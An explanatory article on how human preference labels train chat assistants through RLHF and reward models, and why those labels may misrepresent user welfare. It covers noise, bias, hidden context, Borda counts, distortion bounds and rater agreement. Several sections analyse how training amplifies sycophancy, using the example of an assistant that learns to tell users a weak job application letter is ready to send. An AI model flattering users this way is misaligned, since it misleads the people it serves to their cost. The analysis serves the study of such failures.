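# Human preference labels as a proxy for user welfare

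## How preference labels train a model, and what they stand in for

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models, programs trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then train them further to answer requests usefully, partly with preference labels, which are recorded judgements that one answer is better than another. The raters who make these judgements are mostly paid workers following written instructions. The users who later turn to the assistant for their own purposes have different needs and information from the raters, and they bear the consequences of its answers.

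The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summarising text. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made it famous. The method exists because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision in November 2026, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Developers therefore collect people's choices between answers and fit a formula to them.

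### One label, from the rater's choice to the trained assistant

Suppose a user gives a chatbot a job application letter and asks whether it is ready to send. Answer A warmly praises the letter and corrects two commas. Answer B warns that the opening paragraph could have been written to any employer, and proposes a rewrite. The developer later shows the request and both answers to a rater, who picks A.

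The stored label consists of the request, the chosen answer and the rejected one. It usually doesn't record why the rater chose that answer or what happened to the user afterward. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a binary choice before training, as Lambert notes. The chosen answer may not be good, since it only has to look better to the rater than the rejected one.

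Next the developer trains a reward model, typically a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it gives a single number, r, for any request and answer. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Say the half-trained reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula turns it into a probability of about 0.73 that a rater will choose A. Training then minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the scores predicted the label:

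loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Since the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater had chosen B, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all labels, and a badly predicted label produces a larger adjustment. If 73 of every 100 raters shown this pair chose A, the best-fitting difference in reward would be about 1.

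This formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so a score is not an amount of quality, let alone an amount of benefit. A difference of 1 could come from a hundred hesitant raters or from two camps with firm, opposing preferences, and single scores cannot show which.

In the last step the assistant answers a fresh batch of requests, the reward model scores each answer, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater looks at these answers. To keep the assistant from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, developers subtract a penalty, so that the quantity to maximise is

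r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

where β sets how expensive it is to depart from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the known solution to this problem: the best possible assistant multiplies the old odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). The size of β therefore matters a good deal. Take an assistant that was equally likely to give either answer about the letter, and a score difference of 1. With β at 1, the optimum is to give answer A 73% of the time, which mirrors the raters' split. With β at 0.02, the value OpenAI used for an early assistant called InstructGPT, the odds grow by a factor of exp(50), and the optimum is to give answer A practically always. A real training run lasts a limited number of steps and need not get there. Still, a modest lead among raters can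 become near-uniform behaviour in the product.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to avoid training a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), scores an answer by how much its probability has changed during training and fits the language model directly to the labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. This makes training simpler, but it still relies on the same labels and the same assumption about how people choose.

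### Who the raters were and what OpenAI told them

Companies publish little about how they choose and instruct raters, so InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is still the standard example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI found through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

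Candidates first took a screening test. They flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate requests, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. OpenAI compared the flags and rankings with its own researchers' and applied a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. This is a sensible way to find careful workers, but it also made the job harder to get for anyone whose taste differed from the researchers'. Only 19 of the raters answered a later demographic survey. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

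The raters ranked between four and nine answers to each request, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 requests, most of them from OpenAI's customers and the rest written by the raters. For the training labels, OpenAI asked the raters to infer what the author of a request had meant, to skip the request if they could not tell, and to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. In borderline cases, the evaluation instructions told them to consider which answer they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help with the task.

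Instructions like these can affect how the trained model behaves. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged this way partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility".

The raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is fair evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of the 40 people who labelled its training data. But the second group came from the same vendors and did the same kind of paid work, so its preferences are weaker evidence about users.

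Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to three groups. The first was the raters, who disagreed with one another on many examples. The second was the researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. The third was OpenAI's customers, whose requests made up most of the data. Those customers were an unusual group, because for most of the project they were selected from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. A customer who builds a product on the model also may not have its end users' well-being in mind. The paper gives the example of a company that wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform.

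### Where human labels enter training now

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert divides the training that follows text prediction into three kinds: imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used roughly a million examples for imitation, a million preference pairs and 10,000 checkable problems. The published recipe for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 relies far more on checkable problems, but its final stage also uses reward models for general preferences. No program can check whether a job application letter is ready to send, so training on requests like that still depends on the judgement of a person or a model.

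Preference labels often come from an AI model instead of a person. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent. An AI judge may compare two answers using written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, or grade an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that request. Machine-written text has largely replaced human writing in the imitation stage, but the shift is less clear for preference labels. In academic experiments, AI labels are often about as good as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know how much of each the latest models use. NVIDIA has combined human labels with AI feedback in several of its models, and some researchers send the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a machine. People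 also write prompts, principles and the reference answers used in evaluations. Many products collect a thumbs-up, or a choice between two answers, from users themselves, though a company may use this feedback only to compare models, not to train them.

Lambert offers a rule of thumb: human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased in ways that a model can absorb. Noise is less harmful than bias because random errors cancel out over many labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a reason to doubt that human labels have little bias. In two datasets of human ratings, they found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions, and collecting more labels does not cancel such errors. AI labels don't solve the problem either, because an AI judge applies criteria that a company's staff or another model wrote.

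### Approval, considered preference and welfare

When the applicant reads answer A and clicks the thumbs-up, the click records approval, a favourable reaction at the time. A considered preference is what she would still choose on another day, after thinking it over, with the question worded differently. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research for some signs of a considered preference, which are that it stays stable over time and across equivalent wordings, fits the person's related attitudes, and predicts what the person does. Welfare is how well her life goes, including what follows from the answer after she closes the chat window, which may be an interview or another month without a reply.

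Economists often infer preferences from choices, but many philosophers and economists object to inferring welfare from preferences. People prefer things because of what they believe about them, and those beliefs can be false. If the applicant prefers answer A only because she wrongly thinks her letter is strong, giving her that answer does her no good, even by her own standards. People also want things for reasons other than their own benefit, as anonymous donors do. Wants adapt to circumstances too, so someone who has been rejected forty times may come to want nothing more than a kind word. Lambert mentions a further complication, raised by a minority of economists, that people have preferences about their own preferences, as when the applicant enjoys praise but wishes she didn't.

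People's preferences are still valuable evidence about their welfare. The applicant knows her own aims better than a stranger does, and a company that overrides her choices to benefit her may well be wrong about what would. But this evidence is strongest when people choose for themselves, know the relevant facts and can foresee the results. A rater who judges somebody else's letter is not choosing for herself, and may not know the facts or foresee the results either.

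### Three gaps between a label and a benefit

A label may not reflect a settled preference, because the rater who picked answer A may not have had one. Ghafouri and colleagues point to a 1964 study of public opinion in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly random replies on several issues. Many seem to have had no opinion and to have supplied one because they were asked. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, and a different layout or wording would have produced a different preference. Raters can also interpret the instructions differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. A rater who has never hired anyone could easily be in any of these positions when comparing two replies about a stranger's letter. How far the survey findings apply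 to preference labels is an empirical question. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract political question, and that raters' preferences are probably real where one answer is clearly better.

Even a rater with a firm and stable view doesn't know the applicant's circumstances. The deadline may be in twenty minutes, which would make a full rewrite useless, or the employer may throw out generic letters, which would make one essential. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who has only the text of a request may misread what its author intended, and add that their raters could not see where an answer would appear. Lambert lists as an open question whether preferences gathered from professionals at work carry over to the people who use the product. This gap between raters and users could be narrowed if the people who write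 requests also labeled the answers. But Lambert reports a question, inspired by the InstructGPT researcher John Schulman, about whether they should, given the danger of sycophancy, which means training a model to flatter or agree with people where the facts or their interests do not warrant it.

An applicant who judges the answers herself knows her deadline and her trade, but she still votes before the employer has read the letter. She may sincerely give answer A a thumbs-up, send the letter and hear nothing. Raters can't predict outcomes any better. Early in the InstructGPT project, OpenAI had them mark answers as potentially harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. What users prefer can therefore differ from what benefits them.

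Fixing one gap between preference labels and user welfare can leave another unchanged. Asking raters the same question twice identifies those with no stable view, but it gives the developer no information about an applicant's deadline. Training on users' own votes takes the deadline into account, but it also rewards the model for pleasing the applicant by saying that a weak letter is ready to send.

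## What theory says a reward learned from mixed labels can represent

A reward model gives each answer a single score, whatever mix of random mistakes, shared biases and real differences between people produced the labels. Random mistakes do fairly little damage. Shared biases and differences between people can lead the model to score the less beneficial answer higher, even with unlimited labels and a perfect fit.

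### Random and directional error

Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but a quarter of all labels flip at random because people misread an answer or click the wrong button. Of every 100 labels, 67.5 of the 90 for A stay with A and 2.5 of the 10 for B switch to A, so A appears to win 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this shrinks the score gap between the answers from 2.20 to 0.85. A still leads, and collecting more labels makes that lead more certain. In general, a flip rate of ε turns a true share p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which preserves the order of the answers as long as ε is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information about which answer raters prefer, and above it the order reverses.

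Strong preferences shrink more than weak ones. With a quarter of labels flipped, no answer can appear to win more than 75% of the time, so no gap can exceed 1.10. The gap for a 99% preference falls from 4.60 to 1.07, while the gap for a 60% preference falls only from 0.41 to 0.20. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers, since Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that this requires only the right order. It matters more in RLHF, where the penalty for departing from the starting model is weighed against the size of each gap, so compressed scores make the assistant change less than the raters' real preferences would justify.

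A developer who knows the flip rate can undo the damage. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes such a known rate, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss for one label as

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label as recorded) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

With a quarter of labels flipped, this loss is 1.5 times the ordinary loss minus 0.5 times the loss for the reversed label. Summed over 70 labels for A and 30 for B, it equals the ordinary loss on 90 labels for A and 10 for B. In practice nobody knows the flip rate, and *Provably Robust DPO* suggests tuning it on held-out data. Real flips are also not spread evenly. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) treats flips that fall mostly on close pairs as the more realistic case. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate rate for each item and can train against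 the recorded label where that rate exceeds one half.

Directional errors are worse than random ones because they can more easily reverse the order of two answers. Suppose 60% of raters would choose answer A on quality, but 30% of all judgements go to answer B because it is longer, regardless of quality. A wins 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of the total, so B now ranks higher. If 30% of the labels were instead flipped at random, A would still win 54%. With the same 60–40 split on quality, B takes the lead once more than one judgement in six goes to it for length alone. A larger dataset with the same bias would estimate the 42% more precisely but would not correct it.

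Training can amplify a bias in the reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) compared answers that endorse a user's false belief, for instance that a weak job application letter is ready to send, with answers that correct it. Light training increases sycophancy if, among the answers the starting model would give, the endorsing ones have a higher average reward. Under heavier training, the highest-scoring answers have more influence, so a few endorsing answers with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

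The 58–42 preference for answer B above corresponds to a score gap of 0.32. Suppose raters had instead favored praise, rather than length, by that margin, and the starting model praised weak letters 10% of the time. The best-scoring assistant would then praise them 74% of the time with the penalty strength β at 0.1, and practically always at InstructGPT's 0.02. Training would have much less to amplify if the starting model almost never praised weak letters.

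This reasoning takes the bias as given and assumes that training reaches its optimum, which real runs may not. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward gaps were common, but a developer can't work out from the formulas alone how biased a particular set of labels is. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to changes in the rater's state, a source of bias separate from a liking for agreement.

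### Raters who want different things

Often a comparison has no correct label, so neither choice can be called a flipped label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined pairs of answers on which raters disagreed, and found that matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request played a part in over three quarters of the disagreements. A rater who likes short answers has not made a mistake. But a preference label records only which answer a rater prefers, not how much the difference matters to them.

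Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 40% gain 10 from B and nothing from A. If each person always picks their favourite, A wins 60–40, although the average benefit is 0.6 for A and 4 for B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case with this structure. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This spares the majority a small nuisance but deprives poorer students of information they need to work out how to afford college.

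If the same users choose with Bradley–Terry noise, with their benefits as the scores in the formula, B wins. Members of the majority benefit only 1 unit more from A than from B, so they pick A 73% of the time. Members of the minority benefit 10 units more from B, so they almost always pick B. A's overall share is therefore 0.6 × 0.73, or about 44%.

Noise helps here because people slip more often when less is at stake, so the rate of slips is a rough measure of how much they care. Without noise, the majority's choices would look identical whether A was worth 1 unit to them or 1,000. But slips soon become too rare to be a useful measure as the stakes rise. Someone with 5 units at stake already picks their favourite 99.3% of the time, which is hard to tell apart from the 99.995% of someone with 10. If everyone's choices responded three times as strongly to the same benefits, the majority would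 pick A 95% of the time. A's share would rise to 57%, and A, the less beneficial answer, would win again. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) make the general point in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that choices reveal less about intensity as they follow people's utilities more reliably.

Real labels may not show this effect. Sun and colleagues describe one standard reading of the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a fixed true score, each rater adds a personal bias, and the differences between these biases follow the same bell-shaped curve for every pair. Real hesitation need not follow that curve. A tired rater may make mistakes on a comparison that matters a great deal, and a rater with strong views on bullet points may choose consistently even when the choice doesn't matter. Paid raters are also not choosing for themselves, so even a perfect measure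 of their hesitation would not measure the applicant's gain.

### One score and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a label without being recorded alongside it hidden context. The rater's identity is one example, and so are the applicant's deadline and the instructions under which the rater was working. They asked what a single reward function becomes when developers fit it to labels with hidden context, and proved that it ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others on average:

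Borda count of a = average, over all answers b, of the share of people who choose a over b

(Comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win.) The proof uses the fact that minimizing the loss makes each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. If the scores predict too few wins for an answer, raising its score reduces the loss, and if they predict too many, lowering its score does. An answer with more total wins therefore gets a higher score, regardless of which opponents it beat or how strongly people felt about the comparisons.

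A three-answer example in the paper's appendix shows what can go wrong. The benefits below come from that example, applied here to three possible replies to the job applicant. The hidden context is how much time the applicant has and how polished the letter already is.

| | Full rewrite | Quick fixes | General checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of users: time to revise | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30%: deadline in minutes | 0 | 3 | 2 |
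| 10%: same deadline, wording already polished | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average benefit | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Fitted reward | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

The full rewrite has by far the highest average benefit. It also beats each of the other replies 60–40, so majority preference and average benefit agree here. The quick fixes still get the highest score, because they beat the checklist 90–10 and the rewrite beats it only 60–40. No set of single scores can match all three results. If quick fixes win 90% of the time against the checklist and the rewrite wins 60%, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that quick fixes should beat the rewrite 86% of the time, but they win only 40%. The scores in the bottom row of the table are the best compromise, and they predict that 54% of people prefer quick fixes to the rewrite. An assistant strongly optimized for these scores would stop offering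 the rewrite.

Without the checklist in the comparisons, the rewrite wins 60–40. So the ranking of two answers depends on which other answers the developer included. Voters can also change the ranking by misreporting their preferences. If the users with time to revise claimed to prefer the checklist to the quick fixes, the rewrite would come first. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who vote on a product's answers might.

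Writers on this problem often cite Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result that no way of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that the order of two options should not depend on a third. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites the theorem as motivation but grants that its formal conditions do not transfer directly to RLHF. The Borda result is the better guide here because it applies to the fitting procedure itself.

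The fitted reward ranks answers by average benefit if hidden context makes people's benefits vary around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently across answers. Ordinary inattention may come close to meeting these conditions. The applicant's deadline does not, because it ruins the value of a rewrite without affecting the value of a checklist.

Combining the labels differently would not solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two populations choosing between answer A, which leaves everybody as they were, and answer B. In the first population, half the people gain 3 from B and half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. In the second, half gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average loss of 1. If each person picks the answer that is better for them, both populations split 50–50, so no method could learn from these labels whether B does good or harm on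 average.

The theorem about the Borda count assumes unlimited labels, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward function that can give each answer whatever score fits best. Real training meets none of these conditions. Sun and colleagues note that a given answer typically appears in just one comparison, so most scores have to be estimated from similar requests and answers. The resulting reward model can be worse than the theorem implies. A perfect fit to all the labels would give the two answers in a closely divided pair similar scores. But when Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every individual rater's label rather than on majority votes, the gap between scores was about as large for divided pairs as for pairs where raters agreed.

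Inferring the hidden context from the prompt can also help, when the prompt reveals it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context with a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They checked the fitted reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, while one trained on both sets preferred it 25.1% of the time. But to get this result they had to use GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data under the opposite instruction, because with the original labels the reward model could infer from the prompt which instruction the rater had followed and score the answers accordingly. The experiment shows that hidden context can do damage,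 but in a dataset altered to hide that context.

### How much average benefit can go missing

The two populations that split 50–50 can be told apart once people choose with Bradley–Terry noise, because B then wins 61% of the time in the first and 39% in the second. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much benefit users can still lose when the noise is as informative as the model assumes. It uses a quantity from voting theory called distortion, which is the average benefit from the best possible assistant divided by the average benefit from the trained assistant, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users may get as little as half the benefit they could have had.

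Their assumptions are kind to the developer. The people who compare answers are a random sample of the users, so the gap between raters and users disappears. Comparisons are unlimited in number. Gölz and colleagues treat one request at a time, and let training produce any mix of answers that the penalty allows. Each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and everybody chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with k times the difference in benefit in place of the difference in scores. Here k measures how closely choices follow benefit (their paper writes it as β). If each person supplies one comparison, Gölz and colleagues proved that no training method can guarantee a distortion below

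(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

For RLHF without a penalty, they proved an upper limit equal to the square of this number.

| k | How often someone picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The middle row is Gölz and colleagues' own illustration, and they call 2.34 a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee. When k is small, the choice curve is nearly straight, so the average share of wins reflects the average difference in benefit. The rows get worse going down because the curve flattens at both ends as k grows, and a large difference in benefit then changes the share of wins little more than a moderate one.

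In the example behind the lower limit, k is 4.6, and 19% of users gain 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 81% gain 0.1 from every answer except the special one, which gives them nothing. The minority votes for the special answer nearly every time, while the majority votes against it only a little more often than not, because the difference to them is so small. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50–50 and the special answer can't be identified from the labels. Yet its average benefit is 0.19, against 0.08 for each of the others. With very many answers, a method that has to guess will almost never find it.

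RLHF can do considerably worse than this unavoidable loss. Without a penalty for departing from the starting model, its distortion is at least about k when k is large. With the usual penalty, it can grow exponentially in k. The bad case involves three answers. Raters mostly compare the first two with a popular third one, but the starting model hardly ever gives the third, and the penalty stops training from making it common. The assistant therefore almost always gives one of the first two, and the reward model fits the comparison between them badly because it made up so little of the data. The reward model can score an answer that a tiny minority loves above one with a far higher average benefit. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. If the developer picks the two answers in each comparison in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit.

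An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the best possible guarantee under all these conditions. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head votes, without giving each answer a score. It still loses the benefit in the 50–50 population above, as any method must.

These are worst cases, with populations chosen to make the method fail. The exponential result also depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model tends to give. Developers often sample both answers in a comparison from the model they are about to train, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do without this mismatch.

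Brodkey and colleagues offer some evidence about more ordinary populations. They treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as benefits and simulated one noise-free comparison per person. The theory guarantees nothing without noise, but Nash learning had a distortion of only 1.28 for the worst-served of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Serving coffees at random gave a lower distortion for the worst-served group, 1.12, because learning from the whole population raised average benefit but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, an AI model playing different personas rated six answers to why the sky is blue. Nash learning had a distortion of 1.36, compared with 1.74 for choosing answers at random.

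So typical losses may be far below the worst case. But four coffees are a small set of options, and most people's ratings of them differ modestly. The choice of coffee also matters much less than whether a low-income student hears about a grant. Brodkey and colleagues also did not test RLHF.

### When people choose what they don't want

All of these results assume that, apart from mistakes, people choose what benefits them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) drop that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, which is about media platforms. In their running example, a party guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. If the host assumes the guest wants more and refills the bowl, the guest may end up worse off.

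In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants. After each post or video, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and if so the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It remains interested after each item with probability q, and while it is interested it gets an average value v from each item. The time spent on an item would have been worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the averages are

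session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the user wants. The second covers the part where the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going.

Let v be 2, W be 1 and q be 0.8, with no impulsive pull. The average session lasts 5 items and the net benefit is 5. The platform then changes its content, and the average session grows to 9 items. If the new content held the user's real interest for longer, raising q to 0.89, the benefit has risen to 9. If it only became harder to put down, raising p to 0.8, the benefit has fallen to 1. The average length is the same in both cases, and measuring it more precisely by recording more sessions would not show the platform which change it had made.

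A platform that keeps raising p to lengthen sessions maximizes engagement at the point where the user's net benefit reaches zero, because beyond that point the user stops visiting. If more tempting content is also more valuable, raising p can benefit the user at first. In this example, if v rises from 2 toward 3 as p increases, the net benefit rises from 5 to about 6.5 as sessions lengthen from 5 items to 6. It then declines, reaching zero when sessions are 14 or 15 items long. Engagement therefore rises with the user's benefit only until sessions reach about 6 items, and the session data don't show when that point has been passed.

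Kleinberg and colleagues did not model chat assistants or paired comparisons, so applying their result to preference labels is an analogy. The analogy fits users' own votes best. An applicant who clicks on the flattering reply may be acting on impulse, and a million such clicks from people in the same mood would be no better evidence of what they want on reflection. Paid raters who follow written instructions are less likely to be swayed by a compliment meant for someone else, although they may have their own snap reactions to length or tone. In the model, the reflective self also knows its own interests, whereas an applicant can choose calmly and still misjudge the employer.

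Whether a user keeps coming back carries some information about the reflective self, because in the model that self decides whether to visit. This evidence is weak, since return visits show only that the expected net benefit is not negative. It also arrives late. In the example, the benefit can fall from 5 to zero before the user stops visiting and the platform can detect a problem.

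## How often raters agree with each other and with themselves

A split vote can come from random mistakes or from lasting differences between people, and researchers can't tell which from the vote alone. The distinction matters because random mistakes damage a reward model far less. Showing the same comparison to several raters gives researchers some evidence about the cause, and showing it to the same rater twice gives them more.

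### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same answer. Some of this agreement would occur even if neither of them read the answers. Suppose two raters compare a flattering and a critical reply to each of 100 job application letters, and choose the same reply 76 times. If each of them picks the flattering reply for 80 of the letters, chance alone would make them agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

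kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each rater had picked the flattering reply only half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 76% agreement would give a kappa of 0.52.

A weighted kappa counts large disagreements, such as "much better" against "much worse", more heavily than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scores as well as choices. None of these statistics measures whether a label is right, since two raters who enjoy flattery can both prefer a flattering response that does nothing to improve an applicant's letter.

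An agreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is spread across comparisons. If two raters agree 73% of the time, raters might split 84 to 16 on every comparison, or they might be unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. An even split can come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences, or from people whose own answers vary from day to day.

Self-consistency, which is how often a rater gives the same judgment when shown the same item again, helps to tell these apart. If all raters had the same odds of choosing answer A and chose afresh each time, a rater would agree with herself exactly as often as with a colleague. Lasting differences between people push self-consistency above the agreement rate. For a single comparison and a large pool of raters,

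self-consistency − agreement rate = 2 × (variance between raters in their chance of choosing A)

Suppose half the raters choose the flattering reply 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. When shown the same pair of replies again, each rater would repeat their choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but two raters picked at random would agree only 50% of the time. If every rater chose by tossing a coin, both figures would be 50%. Raters may also remember their earlier choice, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

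### From the early laboratory figures to recent datasets

In OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing text, raters agreed with the company's researchers on 77% of comparisons, and even the researchers, who were familiar with the task, agreed with one another on only 73%. For InstructGPT, the agreement rate was 73% among the raters who produced training labels and 77% among a separate group who only evaluated the model. Agreement was lower in Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, at about 63% between researchers and crowdworkers. If both answers are equally likely to win, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46 and 63% to a kappa of 0.26.

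Zhang and colleagues examined what such disagreements are about, using two newer datasets whose prompts come mostly from real conversations with chatbots. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They could call a tie, or mark one answer as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

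A pair counted as divergent if raters favored different answers, unless every judgment was a tie or only a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so it overstates how much raters agreed.

One dissenter among four raters is not unusual. If raters split 84 to 16 on every comparison, about half of all comparisons would have at least one dissenter. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. These disagreements are more striking because they are hard to explain as hesitation between two nearly equal answers.

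Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divergent pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories under four headings. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Heading | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer described itself and the other displayed a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
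| Response style | Length | On whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Two comparisons of regional Chinese hot pots, one as a numbered list and one under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical than the other | 10% | 10% |
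| Refusals | Safety | On physically disciplining a pet, one answer rejected the idea and the other listed methods | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Given a garbled sum, one answer called it impossible to evaluate and the other attempted it | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | One answer helped to design a video game about overthrowing the US government and the other declined | 5% | 4% |
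| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | Asked why Latinos are privileged, one answer made a general remark and the other corrected the premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content | To a question about finding generators in number theory, one answer offered a method for finding prime numbers | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Raters as a group tend to favor long answers, but these pairs show that individual raters disagree about how long an answer should be. Errors also cause disagreement because one rater may spot a mistake that another misses, or both may spot it and differ about how much it matters.

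Three members of the team independently labeled the causes of disagreement for 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, so they did not always agree on the cause. The team also inferred the causes from the text of the answers without asking the raters for their reasons, so a difference in length that a researcher noticed may not be the reason for a rater's choice.

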